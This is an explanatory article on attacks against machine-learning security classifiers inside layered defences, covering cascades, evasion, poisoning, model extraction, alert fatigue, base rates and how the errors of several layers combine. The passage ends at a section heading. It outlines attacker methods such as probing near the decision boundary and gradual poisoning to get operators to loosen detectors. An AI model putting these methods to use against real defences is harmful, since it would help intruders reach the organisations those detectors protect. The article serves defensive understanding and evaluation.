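# Attacks on machine-learning security classifiers inside layered defences

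## Machine-learning detectors and the defences around them

A security classifier is a learned model that labels files, messages, network traffic or events as malicious or benign. Email providers use these models to catch spam and phishing, antivirus companies use them to catch malware (software that makes a device do harmful things), and many organisations use them to detect intruders on their networks. They are attractive because a model trained on many examples can flag even files that no one has seen before, while a hand-written rule catches only what its writer anticipated. But the model learns only statistical patterns, and an attacker who works out which patterns it uses can make a malicious file resemble the benign examples.

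A security classifier is usually one part of a pipeline that runs from raw input to response, with steps for parsing, routing, signatures, classifiers, alerts, triage and action, in that order. This design follows the principle of defence in depth, which arranges several protective layers so that the failure of one does not by itself let the attacker succeed. Vendors keep most details of how they join the layers secret, so Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built OBELISK, an open imitation of a commercial detector, described in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. Its timings, together with what Google and Microsoft have published about their own products, give a reasonable idea of how these pipelines are structured.

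### A score and a threshold

Most of these models output a score s(x), where x is the input in the numerical form that the model works on. The score might be an estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the input is malicious. The input is labelled malicious if s(x) is at least a threshold t, and benign otherwise. Training fixes the function s, but the operator chooses t, based on whether the organisation would rather tolerate more false alarms or more missed attacks.

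Suppose a mail system checks 10,000 attachments, of which 100 are malicious, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The true-positive rate is the share of malicious inputs that the classifier flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1 per cent. Lowering t never reduces either rate and may raise both, so a true-positive rate means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. Ponte and colleagues, for example, compare their detectors at a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent. Neither rate depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of attachments that are malicious, but the base rate largely determines what share of the flags are false.

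### One attachment, from arrival to retraining

An employee in an accounts department receives an email with a Windows program attached, disguised as an invoice. The program would give an outsider control of the computer.

The mail system first has to identify the file's type so that it can send the file to the right scanner. It can't rely on the file name, because the sender chose it. Antivirus products have specialised scanners for programs, scripts and PDFs, which are too resource-intensive to run on every file. Google identifies file types with a small neural network, which Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Magika*. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file and picks the most probable of 113 content types (newer versions cover more), taking about 5.77 milliseconds per file when it processes files in bulk. Some providers ban executable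 attachments outright, so they can block a file based on its type alone. This employer's provider does not, so the file goes on to the scanner for Windows programs. Magika also has an "unknown" class for data that fits none of its types, and somebody has to decide in advance which scanner, if any, receives those files. Google put the share of unidentified files at 3 per cent.

The next step, signature matching, compares the file with byte patterns from known malware (the blocklist) and with the digital fingerprints of known good programs (the allowlist). The order of these first two steps varies. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gmail matches signatures before routing. The comparison takes hundredths of a second. A blocklist match ends the inspection with a malicious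 verdict, and an allowlist match ends it with a benign one. Signatures have no threshold to tune. An operator who gets too many false alarms from one can remove it or train a classifier that uses signature matches as features, which is somewhat slower. The fake invoice is a new variant and matches neither list.

A static model then examines the file without running it, using features such as its headers, metadata and byte statistics. In OBELISK, extracting those features is the slow part, taking about 0.26 seconds per file. This stage uses two thresholds instead of the single threshold t. The designer chooses a small number δ, and the system labels the file benign if its score is at most δ, labels it malicious if its score is at least 1 − δ, and otherwise forwards it to the next stage. With δ = 0.01, the system lets through a file that scores 0.004, blocks one that scores 0.995, and forwards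 one that scores 0.3.

This arrangement is called a cascade. Fast layers decide the easy cases and pass only the uncertain ones to slower layers. An early exit is a decision that ends the inspection before the input reaches the later layers. Cascades exist to save time. If the static model had only an upper threshold, every benign program would have to go through the slowest analysis before anyone could use it. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) described the same design in Windows Defender, where the first and fastest layers caught the vast majority of malware and only rare or more advanced threats reached later layers.

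Our attachment scores 0.3 and goes to a sandbox, an isolated environment where the system runs the program and records its operating-system calls, network connections and changes to files. A behavioural model then scores the record. OBELISK uses an emulator, software that imitates Windows, and needs about 8.1 seconds per file. Commercial email products can take much longer. Microsoft's Safe Attachments opens attachments in a virtual environment after the ordinary antivirus scan and typically finishes within 15 minutes. Microsoft's *Examine how Safe Attachments protect against malicious attachments* describes an option that delivers the message text at once, with a placeholder where the attachment will appear if it passes. A malicious attachment goes to quarantine, where the security team can deal with it.

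Attackers can exploit the limits of sandboxes. A sandbox stops after a fixed time and follows only one path through the program in each run. Some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and does nothing harmful if it finds them. Some files crash the analysis, so the designers of an automatic pipeline must choose how to classify them by default. Treating these files as malicious adds false alarms, while treating them as benign lets some malware in.

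Suppose the fake invoice does nothing suspicious and passes. When the employee opens it, the defence moves to the endpoint, the employee's own computer. Microsoft Defender Antivirus runs lightweight models on the device that return a verdict within milliseconds. For an unknown threat, it sends metadata or the file itself to a cloud service for closer analysis. Monitoring continues once a program is running. According to Microsoft, a suspicious sequence of behaviour on the device triggers cloud models that examine the process tree, the record of which program started which. Delay is riskier at this stage because the malware may already be active while the cloud models examine the evidence.

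If the endpoint software rates the behaviour as suspicious but not suspicious enough to block, it sends an alert to the security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch an organisation's alerts and respond to them. An analyst there triages the alerts, deciding which to investigate and which to close. The analysts' working time limits how many alerts the team can handle in a day, which is called its alert budget. A case that the first analyst cannot settle goes to a more experienced colleague or waits in the queue. If the team responds, it might disconnect the computer, change the employee's passwords and delete the same email from other mailboxes.

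Afterwards the file becomes a training example. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on learning systems, Biggio and Roli (2018) list frequent retraining on newly collected data among the standard defences, along with expert checks of the classifier's decisions. Retraining is slow compared with the earlier steps. The versions of OBELISK whose behavioural model learns from all the available records took 100 hours or more to train, mostly to prepare the data. Until an updated model is in place, the old one relies on its earlier training. Through retraining, the labels that the pipeline and its analysts produce can also affect later models.

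A cascade and defence in depth can look alike on a diagram but protect a system very differently. If the static model had given the fake invoice a score of 0.004, the sandbox would never have run, and the mail system would have used only three of its four layers on the file. Ponte and colleagues name the lower threshold as a possible attack surface because an attacker can try to keep a malicious file's score below it.

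### The kill chain

Email is only one stage of an intrusion. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, wrote from Lockheed Martin, the American defence contractor, and adapted a military term, the kill chain, to computer networks. Their version has seven phases:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference proceedings.
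2. Weaponization: the intruder packs a remote access trojan (a program that gives an outsider control) together with an exploit (code that abuses a flaw) into a deliverable file, often a PDF or an Office document.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target's environment.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs, through a software flaw or because a user opens it.
5. Installation: a trojan or backdoor settles on the machine, so that access lasts.
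6. Command and control: the machine contacts an outside server, and the intruder can now operate it by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder copies out data, damages it, or moves on to other machines.

Email attachments, websites and USB sticks were the three most common delivery routes that Lockheed Martin's incident team saw from advanced attackers between 2004 and 2010. A mail filter works at phase three, delivery. If it misses a malicious attachment, other defences can still stop the intruder in the four remaining phases, such as a patched application or a firewall that blocks the outgoing connection.

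Hutchins and colleagues conclude that a single mitigation anywhere breaks the chain, and that attackers therefore have no inherent advantage. But detecting an attack does not by itself mitigate it. Their table of defensive actions lists detecting an attack separately from denying or disrupting it, and an audit log that records a theft does not prevent it. They also note that a detection in a late phase implies that the earlier phases succeeded. An alert from the employee's computer therefore helps only if somebody acts on it before phase seven.

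### Attacks on a learned model

Evasion means changing a malicious input so that a deployed classifier labels it benign. The usual formula treats it as a search. Let f(x) be the label the classifier gives to x, let x′ be the altered input, and let d(x, x′) measure how far apart the two are, for example by counting the features that differ. The attacker wants to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

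which is to say, find the smallest change that alters the label. A second version fixes how much change is allowed and pushes the score as far down as it will go:

minimise s(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max.

Biggio and Roli consider the first version useful for measuring how sensitive a model is and the second a better test of security, since a real attacker has little reason to stop just across the decision boundary. Both searches become much easier if the attacker can compute the gradient of s, the direction in which the score changes fastest. Biggio and Roli trace this kind of attack, which later became famous in image recognition, to work on spam filters in 2004 and 2005. That work showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could trick a linear classifier while leaving the message readable.

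Poisoning happens while the model is learning. The attacker influences the data, labels or tuning, either to make the classifier generally unreliable or to plant a specific error to exploit later. In model extraction, the attacker sends the classifier many inputs and uses its outputs to build a copy. Extraction doesn't directly harm anyone's computer, but the attacker can use the copy to test ways of evading the original.

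How much the attacker knows makes a large difference. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can follow its gradients. Such access is plausible because vendors install some of their models on customers' machines, where an attacker may be able to extract them. A black-box attacker can only observe the model's outputs or imitate the model, which leaves two kinds of attack. Query attacks try inputs on the real system and adjust them based on the outputs. Transfer attacks build the evasive file against a substitute model and then use it on the real one, in the hope that both make the same mistake. Even a black-box attacker knows something about the target, as Biggio and Roli insist. Adding code that never runs can change a static model's verdict but won't affect a model that analyses behaviour, so the attacker must at least have an idea of which kind is in use.

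### Why a program is not a picture

Much of the research on evasion concerns images, which suit the formulas above because an attacker can slightly change the colour of any pixel and still have a valid picture. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, describe how programs differ. Changing one byte may make an instruction invalid and crash the program. If an attacker replaces a call that writes a file with one that reads a file, the program no longer does its job. There is also no obvious sense in which one system call is "close" to another, the way dark brown is close to black.

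*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalises this difficulty. The problem space contains the real objects, such as files or network traffic, which must still work after a change. The feature space contains the numbers the model computes on. A feature mapping φ turns a file z into its features φ(z), and for software this mapping generally cannot be inverted. An attacker may calculate that changing the features to φ(z) + r would fool the model and still not know how to build a program that has those features. Adding one system call, for instance, also means adding valid parameters and importing whatever the call depends on, which add features of their own. The modified program therefore has features φ(z) + r + η, where η represents these side effects. The attacker usually cannot compute η in advance, and it may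 help or spoil the attack. A successful attack in the feature space is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a successful attack with a real file.

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for the altered file. The attacker must be able to make the change, and the file must keep its original behaviour. The change must survive ordinary preprocessing, such as the removal of code that never runs. The file should also look plausible to a person who inspects it.

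That last condition is hard to reconcile with an argument from Nasr and colleagues. An altered photograph of a cat is a successful attack only if people still see a cat, so human perception determines the correct label and limits how much the attacker can change. The correct label for malware depends on whether the file does harm rather than on how it looks to a person. A thousand changed bytes needn't be more conspicuous than ten, since any number of them can sit inside a comment in a web page without altering what the browser displays. Nasr and colleagues still count changed bytes, but as a rough measure of how hard the attack was.

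Whether a malicious file needs to look plausible to a person depends on how far it gets. If an automatic layer settles the case, nobody looks at the file, so plausibility matters only for files that reach an analyst. In spam and phishing, it matters from the start, because the victim has to read the message and believe it. End-to-end evasion means getting a working malicious input past the whole pipeline, not just one model, so the same file may have to get past the static model, the sandbox and the analyst.

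## Why an accurate classifier can still fail at its job

Accuracy is the share of all inputs that a classifier labels correctly, so a blocked invoice and a delivered trojan count equally as errors. The mail system in the earlier table labelled 90 malicious and 9,801 benign attachments correctly out of 10,000, giving it an accuracy of 98.91 per cent. A filter that let everything through would have scored 99 per cent, because 9,900 of the attachments were benign. When nearly all inputs are harmless, a classifier can therefore have high accuracy without detecting any attacks.

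So accuracy is a poor guide even when nobody is trying to manipulate the classifier. The argument that it does not measure security goes further, and it has four premises:

1. An organisation runs a classifier for a purpose, such as keeping malware off its computers or sparing its analysts from reading every log entry.
2. Whether the classifier serves that purpose depends on its labels, but also on how much work its alerts create, how quickly it decides and how people respond to its output.
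3. An attacker who can send inputs to the classifier can try to affect any of these.
4. Accuracy depends only on the labels.

If the premises hold, an attacker can defeat a classifier's purpose without lowering its accuracy, so high accuracy does not show that a system is secure. Correct labels still matter, since a classifier that misses most malware fails however little work it creates. The first premise is hard to dispute and the fourth is true by definition, but the second and third need evidence. In a SOC with unlimited analysts and instant decisions, correct labels might be all that mattered.

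### Attacks on the model's purpose

Nguyen (2017), in *Attacking Machine Learning Models as Part of a Cyber Kill Chain*, proposes defining an attack on a model by the model's purpose. Lowering the accuracy of a network filter meant to drop suspicious packets is an attack in the ordinary sense. Two further cases show why the definition has to cover more than reduced accuracy.

One attack makes the model raise true alerts that look very much like false ones. Analysts have to check each alert by hand, and eventually they burn out. Every label is correct, but the organisation installed the model to reduce the analysts' workload, and it no longer does. The other attack makes the model take much longer to reach a decision. A correct verdict on the fake invoice is of little use if it arrives after the employee has opened the file.

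Nguyen does not explain how an attacker would make true alerts look doubtful, but *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) suggests one way. It lists four goals for someone attacking a neural network. The mildest is confidence reduction, which lowers the model's confidence in its answer without necessarily changing the answer. Suppose the threshold t is 0.5 and the attacker lowers a malicious file's score from 0.98 to 0.55. The classifier still flags the file, but in a queue sorted by score the alert sits among the false alarms. Papernot and colleagues did not test confidence reduction. They experimented on images of handwritten digits, with the more ambitious goal of making the network output a particular wrong digit.

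Nguyen also has a practical objection to judging systems by their accuracy. A table in the paper lists ten machine-learning systems for software-defined networks, in which a central program controls how traffic flows. Four of them reported success rates of 98 or 99 per cent. A security manager choosing between them would also want to know what each costs to maintain, how well it withstands abuse and how its designers collected their data. A rise in false negatives of, say, 0.2 per cent could be trivial in one system but serious in another.

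### A kill chain for machine learning

Nguyen then adapts the seven phases that Hutchins and colleagues described for intrusions, so that they apply to a learned model:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker finds out what kind of model is in use, what it protects against and whether it derives from an open-source project. An insider can help by passing on harmless-sounding facts, such as how many analysts work a shift and how many alerts they get in a day.
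2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares a small set of probes (test inputs) close to where the decision boundary probably lies, with software that adjusts them as the model changes.
3. Delivery: a first wave of probes lands near the boundary. After a while the analysts may tune the model and relax the boundary, so that they treat some true positives as false ones.
4. Exploitation: the attacker sends a fuller set of probes, builds a copy of the model and uses it to predict how the defence will react.
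5. Installation: coordinated probes poison the model, so that it learns to let later attacks through.
6. Command and control: with a safe path past the model, the attacker sets up a hidden channel to compromised machines inside the network.
7. Action: the attacker carries out the real objective.

The first five phases all concern the model, and the intruder gains control inside the network only in the sixth. Nguyen wants analysts to use this chain as they use the original one. Someone who notices a cluster of borderline inputs should ask what the attacker did before and is likely to do next.

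The outcome depends on people as much as on the algorithm. The third phase works only if analysts respond to borderline alerts by loosening the model, and they could just as well tighten it or write a new rule. There is some reason to expect loosening, because Nguyen cites an estimate that intrusion detection systems raise 5 to 20 false alarms for every true one. Analysts therefore routinely tune models to raise fewer alerts, and an overworked team has more reason to do so.

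The fourth phase is more doubtful. Nguyen takes the methods for copying a model from Tramèr and colleagues (2016), who needed an average of 41 queries to copy a simple logistic regression but 54,100 to copy a neural network with 20 hidden nodes. Nguyen accepts that thousands of queries are too many for a protected environment, and suggests that an attacker could settle for a copy that is 90 per cent accurate. That would probably take fewer queries, but Nguyen does not measure how many.

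### The demonstration with cats and lions

Nguyen tried out the chain on the public demo of IBM's Watson Visual Recognition, an online service that trained an image classifier on user-uploaded pictures. Domestic cats stood for normal traffic and female lions for attacks. Nguyen trained four versions of the target model, on 10, 20, 50 and 70 pictures per class, and used the 50-picture version for the rest of the demonstration.

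The imaginary attacker began with 12 probes, six pictures of cats and six of lions, and recorded the class and confidence score that the target returned for each. Nguyen picked the pictures at random, though an attacker limited to a few probes would ideally choose pictures that produce a wide range of scores.

The attacker used the 12 results to set up a second model, on the same IBM service, to predict the target's scores. The candidate attacks were pictures of animals between a house cat and a lion, such as bobcats, cheetahs and jaguars. For each candidate, the second model found the most similar of the 12 probe pictures and gave a confidence for the match. The attacker multiplied that confidence by the target's confidence for the matching picture to get a predicted score. For example, if a bobcat matched one of the cats with a confidence of 0.8, and the target had given that cat 0.7, the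 predicted score would be 0.56 (these numbers are invented). The attacker would then send the candidate with the highest predicted score to the target. If the target's score was close to the prediction, the attacker would make more pictures like that one. Otherwise, the attacker would add the new result to the second model and try another candidate.

The final step was poisoning. The attacker looks for pictures that the target scores at around 50 per cent, on the border between "normal" and "attack", and sends enough of them that the operators may tune the model to accept them. The attacker then repeats the process from the new border. Nguyen compares this to a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating.

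Nguyen describes the poisoning step but reports neither its success rate nor any case in which the target came to accept a lion as a cat. The target was an image classifier with no security role, so the attacker never had to keep a malicious program working, which is the main difficulty that Pierazzi and colleagues describe. The attacker could also build the second model with the target's own technology, which will often be impossible in practice. The experiment included neither of the two cases that motivate the definition, since it had no analysts to wear out and nobody timed the decisions. The purpose-based definition therefore rests on Nguyen's reasoning, and the demonstration mainly illustrates how an attacker might plan.

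The paper ends with four recommendations for people who design security classifiers:

- Think about attack and defence from the beginning. Designers should state what the model is for, what would count as an attack on it and what its accuracy figure means in that setting.
- Make the model auditable. It should keep logs of who changed it, how far it has drifted and what its error rates are, so that operators can return to an earlier version. Ideally it would also indicate whether it is under attack, and in which phase.
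- Follow a secure development process, with code review, testing, protection for the training data and formal verification where that is feasible.
- Produce a model of operating costs, including what false negatives cost.

Nguyen did not test any of these. The second is the most relevant to the poisoning phases, because gradual retuning is much easier to spot and undo if someone has recorded every change. Under the fourth, cost is at least as important as accuracy, as the last part of this section discusses.

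### Integrity and availability

Nguyen says the paper is the first to propose a kill chain for attacks on learned models, and the first to study such attacks in a layered defence where correct classification may not be enough. The first claim is consistent with the older taxonomies discussed here, which contain no kill chain. The second claim is weaker, because a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had already distinguished two ways of harming a learning system.

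*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes integrity attacks from availability attacks. In an integrity attack, the system classifies an intrusion as normal and lets it in. An availability attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes effectively unusable, and administrators may have to switch it off. The paper also lists denial of service as a possible attack on a learner.

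Four years later, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, tied the distinction to what the defender wants. The integrity goal is to keep attackers away from the system's assets, and the availability goal is to keep them from interfering with normal operation. False negatives typically violate the first and false positives the second. A separate distinction is whether the attacker influences the training data. The examples they give for a spam filter fit into a small table:

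| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker influences training** | Sends harmless messages containing the words of a planned spam, so that the filter learns to accept them | Sends spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block normal mail |
| **Attacker only sends inputs** | Rewords a spam until the filter accepts it | Sends spam in the victim's name, so that replies and bounced messages bury the victim's inbox |

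The last example is close to Nguyen's idea. The angry replies and automatic holiday messages are not spam, so a filter that lets them through has labelled them correctly, but the victim still can't find the legitimate mail among them. The 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues also contains a precedent for slower decisions. Spam filters that analyse images can take significantly longer than text-only filters, so an attacker could send many emails with images to delay other messages.

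By then there was also experimental evidence for availability attacks. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. This result is stronger than Nguyen's in one respect, because the researchers measured the damage to a real security classifier.

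The Berkeley group generally describe availability attacks in terms of errors, usually false positives. The new part of Nguyen's definition is an attack that burns out analysts with true positives. Such an attack targets the people who work behind the classifier, and it would not appear in any count of errors.

In 2010 the Berkeley group found few availability attacks on learning components by outsiders who could not influence training. They suspected that an attacker who only wants to disrupt a service has easier ways to do it. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that delay attacks are common when disruption is the attacker's whole aim. The argument is weaker for an intruder who slows or distracts the defence to get something else past it.

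### When almost all events are harmless

Workload can make a classifier fail even when nobody attacks it. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considers a small site with a few dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. Its computers produce about a million log records a day. Axelsson assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million are malicious, a base rate of 0.002 per cent.

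Take each record as one event, and suppose a detector has a true-positive rate of 99 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | about 20 | fewer than 1 | 20 |
| Benign | about 1,000 | about 998,980 | 999,980 |

The detector's accuracy is 99.9 per cent, yet only about 20 of its 1,020 alerts are real, or 2 per cent. In general, if π is the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alerts that are real as

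π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates unless the false-positive rate is tiny too. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring π and assuming that an alert from a 99 per cent reliable detector is probably real.

If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, a day's alerts take 170 hours. One analyst can investigate 48 of them in an eight-hour day. If nothing distinguishes the true alerts from the false ones, those 48 will include on average one of the 20 malicious events, even though the classifier detected nearly all of them.

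Axelsson's own count is lower because he treats ten records as one event. That leaves 100,000 events a day, two of them malicious, and about 100 false alarms, which would take roughly 17 hours to check. The share of real alarms is still about 2 per cent, and he expects the officer would have stopped paying attention by then.

Improving the true-positive rate does little to make alarms more reliable. In Axelsson's example, if a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66 per cent of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70 per cent of intrusions, that figure falls to 58 per cent. But if it catches every intrusion with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2 per cent of its alarms are correct. Axelsson concludes that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, and that designers should judge their number against the number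 of intrusions they expect to find.

The officer also learns very little from the absence of an alarm. Intrusions are so rare that a record without an alarm is at least 99.998 per cent likely to be harmless, even if the detector never raises an alarm.

Axelsson compared his requirement with three sets of published tests and found that several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. A few came close to meeting it, including the best system in an evaluation for DARPA, the American defence research agency. But that evaluation used simulated traffic, and Axelsson could not obtain the data to check it. These measurements are now a quarter of a century old and are a poor guide to current products. The formula still applies, and test sets with a far higher proportion of attacks than ordinary traffic can hide the problem.

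The evidence on how people respond to false alarms is weaker. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. He relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings were false. He also mentions old advice that burglars should tackle an electronic alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. An intruder would benefit in the same way if their alert were one among a thousand, and an attacker can also add false alerts on purpose.

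*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma in which acting on every alert is expensive because so many are false, but a detector is useless if everyone ignores its alerts. It proposes "waiting-time policies", which specify how to respond to alerts.

### Recall within an alert budget

If analysts can handle only so many false alerts, it makes sense to measure how many attacks a detector finds within that limit. Recall within an alert budget (R@B) is the highest recall, or true-positive rate, that a detector can reach while raising at most B false alerts a day. To calculate it, an evaluator sorts the alerts from highest score to lowest and goes down the list until the false ones reach the budget.

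This can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose A and B each examine a million events a day, of which 20 are malicious, with these invented results:

| False alerts a day | Malicious events found by A | Malicious events found by B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11 |
| 100 | 8 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 13 |

At 1,000 false alerts a day, A is clearly better, with a recall of 95 per cent against B's 65 per cent. A team that can handle only ten should choose B, which finds 55 per cent of the malicious events, while A finds 15 per cent. Accuracy barely shows these differences. At 1,000 false alerts it is 99.90 per cent for both detectors, and at ten it is 99.997 per cent for A and 99.998 per cent for B.

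The difference can be just as large in less artificial tests. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured detectors this way in a simulated enterprise. Signatures found 73 per cent of attacks while producing 4,640 false positives a day, but only 1 per cent when limited to 100 a day.

A detector scores well on this measure if it ranks real attacks at the top of the list, which is what an analyst with limited time needs. A rule that only matches or fails to match gives all its alerts the same score, so it cannot rank them. The result also depends on whether the evaluator counts events or whole attacks. If the evaluator counts whole attacks, one true alert near the top is enough for an attack to count as found, even if the detector misses the attack's other traces.

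R@B can be optimistic because the evaluator knows which alerts are false and can stop exactly at the budget. An operator has to set the threshold in advance from past data and may get more false alerts than planned. The budget is also measured in alerts, although the actual limit is analysts' time. If an attacker makes each alert take 30 minutes to investigate instead of ten, as in Nguyen's first case, a team can handle only a third as many, but R@B at the old budget doesn't change.

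### Would a better metric solve the problem?

One might accept all of this and conclude only that accuracy is the wrong formula. The usual alternative is cost-weighted error, which assigns a price to each kind of mistake:

total cost = (missed attacks × cost of a miss) + (false alerts × cost of a false alert).

Cost-weighted error improves on accuracy by weighting each kind of error by its cost. Suppose that each missed malicious event costs 10,000 dollars and each false alert costs ten dollars of an analyst's time. The detector in the base-rate example misses an average of 0.2 malicious events a day and raises 1,000 false alerts, so it costs 12,000 dollars a day. A detector that never raises an alert misses all 20 malicious events and costs 200,000 dollars a day. Cost-weighted error therefore ranks the first detector higher, even though the silent one is more accurate, at 99.998 per cent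 against 99.9 per cent.

Penalties can also depend on the input. In the 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues use a cost function C(x, f(x), y), which assigns a penalty to each combination of an input x, the classifier's label f(x) and the true label y. A defender can then penalise missing ransomware more than missing an advertising program, and could even penalise a correct alert that takes a long time to investigate.

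Even if C weighs each error well, the result still depends on which inputs the evaluator uses. Barreno and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which the defender first chooses a learning procedure. The attacker then chooses how to produce the inputs that the classifier must handle, possibly with some knowledge of the training data and the finished classifier. The total cost is the sum of C over those inputs. An ordinary test set consists of past inputs, so it leaves out the attacker's move.

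In the example, the true-positive rate of 99 per cent is an average over old attacks. Suppose an attacker finds one variant among the 1 per cent that get through and uses it for all 20 malicious events. The daily cost rises from 12,000 to 210,000 dollars, which is more than it would be with no detector, because the false alerts continue. Accuracy falls only from 99.900 to 99.898 per cent. The attacker may not even need to develop an evasion technique. Nguyen cites survey figures for detectors built with evolutionary algorithms, whose sensitivity to new attacks ranged from 66 to 100 per cent depending on the type of attack. An attacker who knows which types a detector often misses can choose one of them.

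The defender can calculate the loss under the worst attack instead of the average one. This is the right approach for security, but it covers only the attacks the evaluator allows for. A detector with a low worst-case loss against reworded spam might still do badly against an attacker who influences its training.

Adding up the harm from each input separately also misses how inputs affect one another. If an analyst can handle 48 alerts a day at ten minutes each, a forty-ninth means that some alert goes unread, and that might be the one that mattered. In the flooded inbox, each holiday reply takes almost no time to read and the filter labels each one correctly, but thousands of them make the inbox unusable.

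C also leaves out response time. An alert that leads the team to disconnect a computer within five minutes can have the same input, predicted label and true label as one that nobody opens until the following week, so C assigns both the same value. A cost model for whole days or whole intrusions could include the analysts' hours, the response delay and the damage done during that delay. To calculate it, an evaluator would need to know the team's size and working habits and the attacker's capabilities, as well as the classifier's error rates.

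## How the errors of several layers combine

The error rates in the previous section belong to a single classifier, but the fake invoice had to get past a mail filter, a sandbox and the software on the employee's computer. If each layer misses 10 per cent of malicious files, multiplying the three rates suggests that only one malicious file in a thousand gets through. Multiplying is the right method, but the later layers' miss rates are usually not 10 per cent for the files that earlier layers missed.

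### Multiplying the miss rates

Let M₁, M₂ and M₃ stand for a miss by the mail filter, the sandbox and the endpoint software. The chance that a malicious file passes all three is

P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂),

where the vertical bar means "given". The sandbox's factor is its miss rate on files that the mail filter has already missed, and the endpoint software's factor is its miss rate on files that have passed both the others. This formula holds however much the layers have in common. Layers are independent if a miss by one has no bearing on whether the others miss too. Each factor is then just the layer's ordinary miss rate, so three independent layers let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all malicious files, or 0.1 per cent.

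Malware that gets past a mail filter tends to be new or well disguised, which can make it harder for the sandbox to detect as well. Suppose the mail filter, sandbox and endpoint software each miss 10 per cent of malware. If their errors were independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent, would get through all three. But if malware that passes the mail filter passes the sandbox 60 per cent of the time, and then passes the endpoint software 50 per cent of the time, the share that gets through is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3 per cent, which is 30 times as much. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this, because each can still miss only 10 per cent of malware overall.

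*SAGE* (2026), a framework for guarding generative AI systems, states that layers can't jointly miss more than the best of them misses alone, even if their errors aren't independent. In the example, the combined miss rate could be anything up to 10 per cent, at which point the sandbox and endpoint software would add nothing. *SAGE* calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", because layers that share training data or infrastructure fail together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that people recommend layers without working out what each one is worth. In the example, the sandbox catches 90 per cent of malware when tested alone, but only 40 per cent of the malware that reaches it.

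An attacker who can revise a file and resend it until the mail filter accepts it raises the first factor from 0.1 to 1. The result is 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so 30 per cent of these files get past the whole defence, assuming the revisions don't affect the later layers.

Retrying also changes how the attacker's work adds up. If the three layers are independent and the attacker learns only whether the whole attack succeeded, finding a file that passes takes 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker with copies of the layers could work on them one at a time, keep whatever worked, and need only about 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 attempts. This assumes that a change that fools one layer doesn't alert another. De Lucia and Cotton (2020), in *A Network Security Classifier Defense*, accordingly write the attacker's total cost as a sum,

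C = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ,

where tᵢ is the time needed to defeat layer i. In their illustration, one classifier takes 336 hours to defeat and another takes 672, so the pair takes 1,008. The sum is too high if work on one layer also helps against the next.

### The price in false alarms

If any layer can block a file, a benign file also has to pass all of them. Three independent layers, each with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, together block 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97 per cent of benign files. For the 9,900 benign attachments in the earlier mail system, that means about 294 false alarms, compared with 99 for a single layer.

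Dependence between the layers' errors helps limit false positives. If all three layers wrongly flag the same benign files, the combined false-positive rate stays at 1 per cent. A designer would therefore like the layers to flag the same benign files but miss different malicious ones.

The designer could also require all three layers to flag a file before blocking it. With the same independent layers, the two rules give very different results:

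| Rule | Malicious files missed | Benign files blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any layer can block | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| All three must flag the file | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

A fair comparison between one layer and three also has to use the same combined false-positive rate. To keep that rate at 1 per cent, three independent layers must each have a rate of about 0.33 per cent. This requires a higher threshold, at which each layer will probably miss more than 10 per cent of malware. Without this adjustment, some of the apparent benefit of extra layers comes from accepting more false alarms.

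### When a benign verdict ends the inspection

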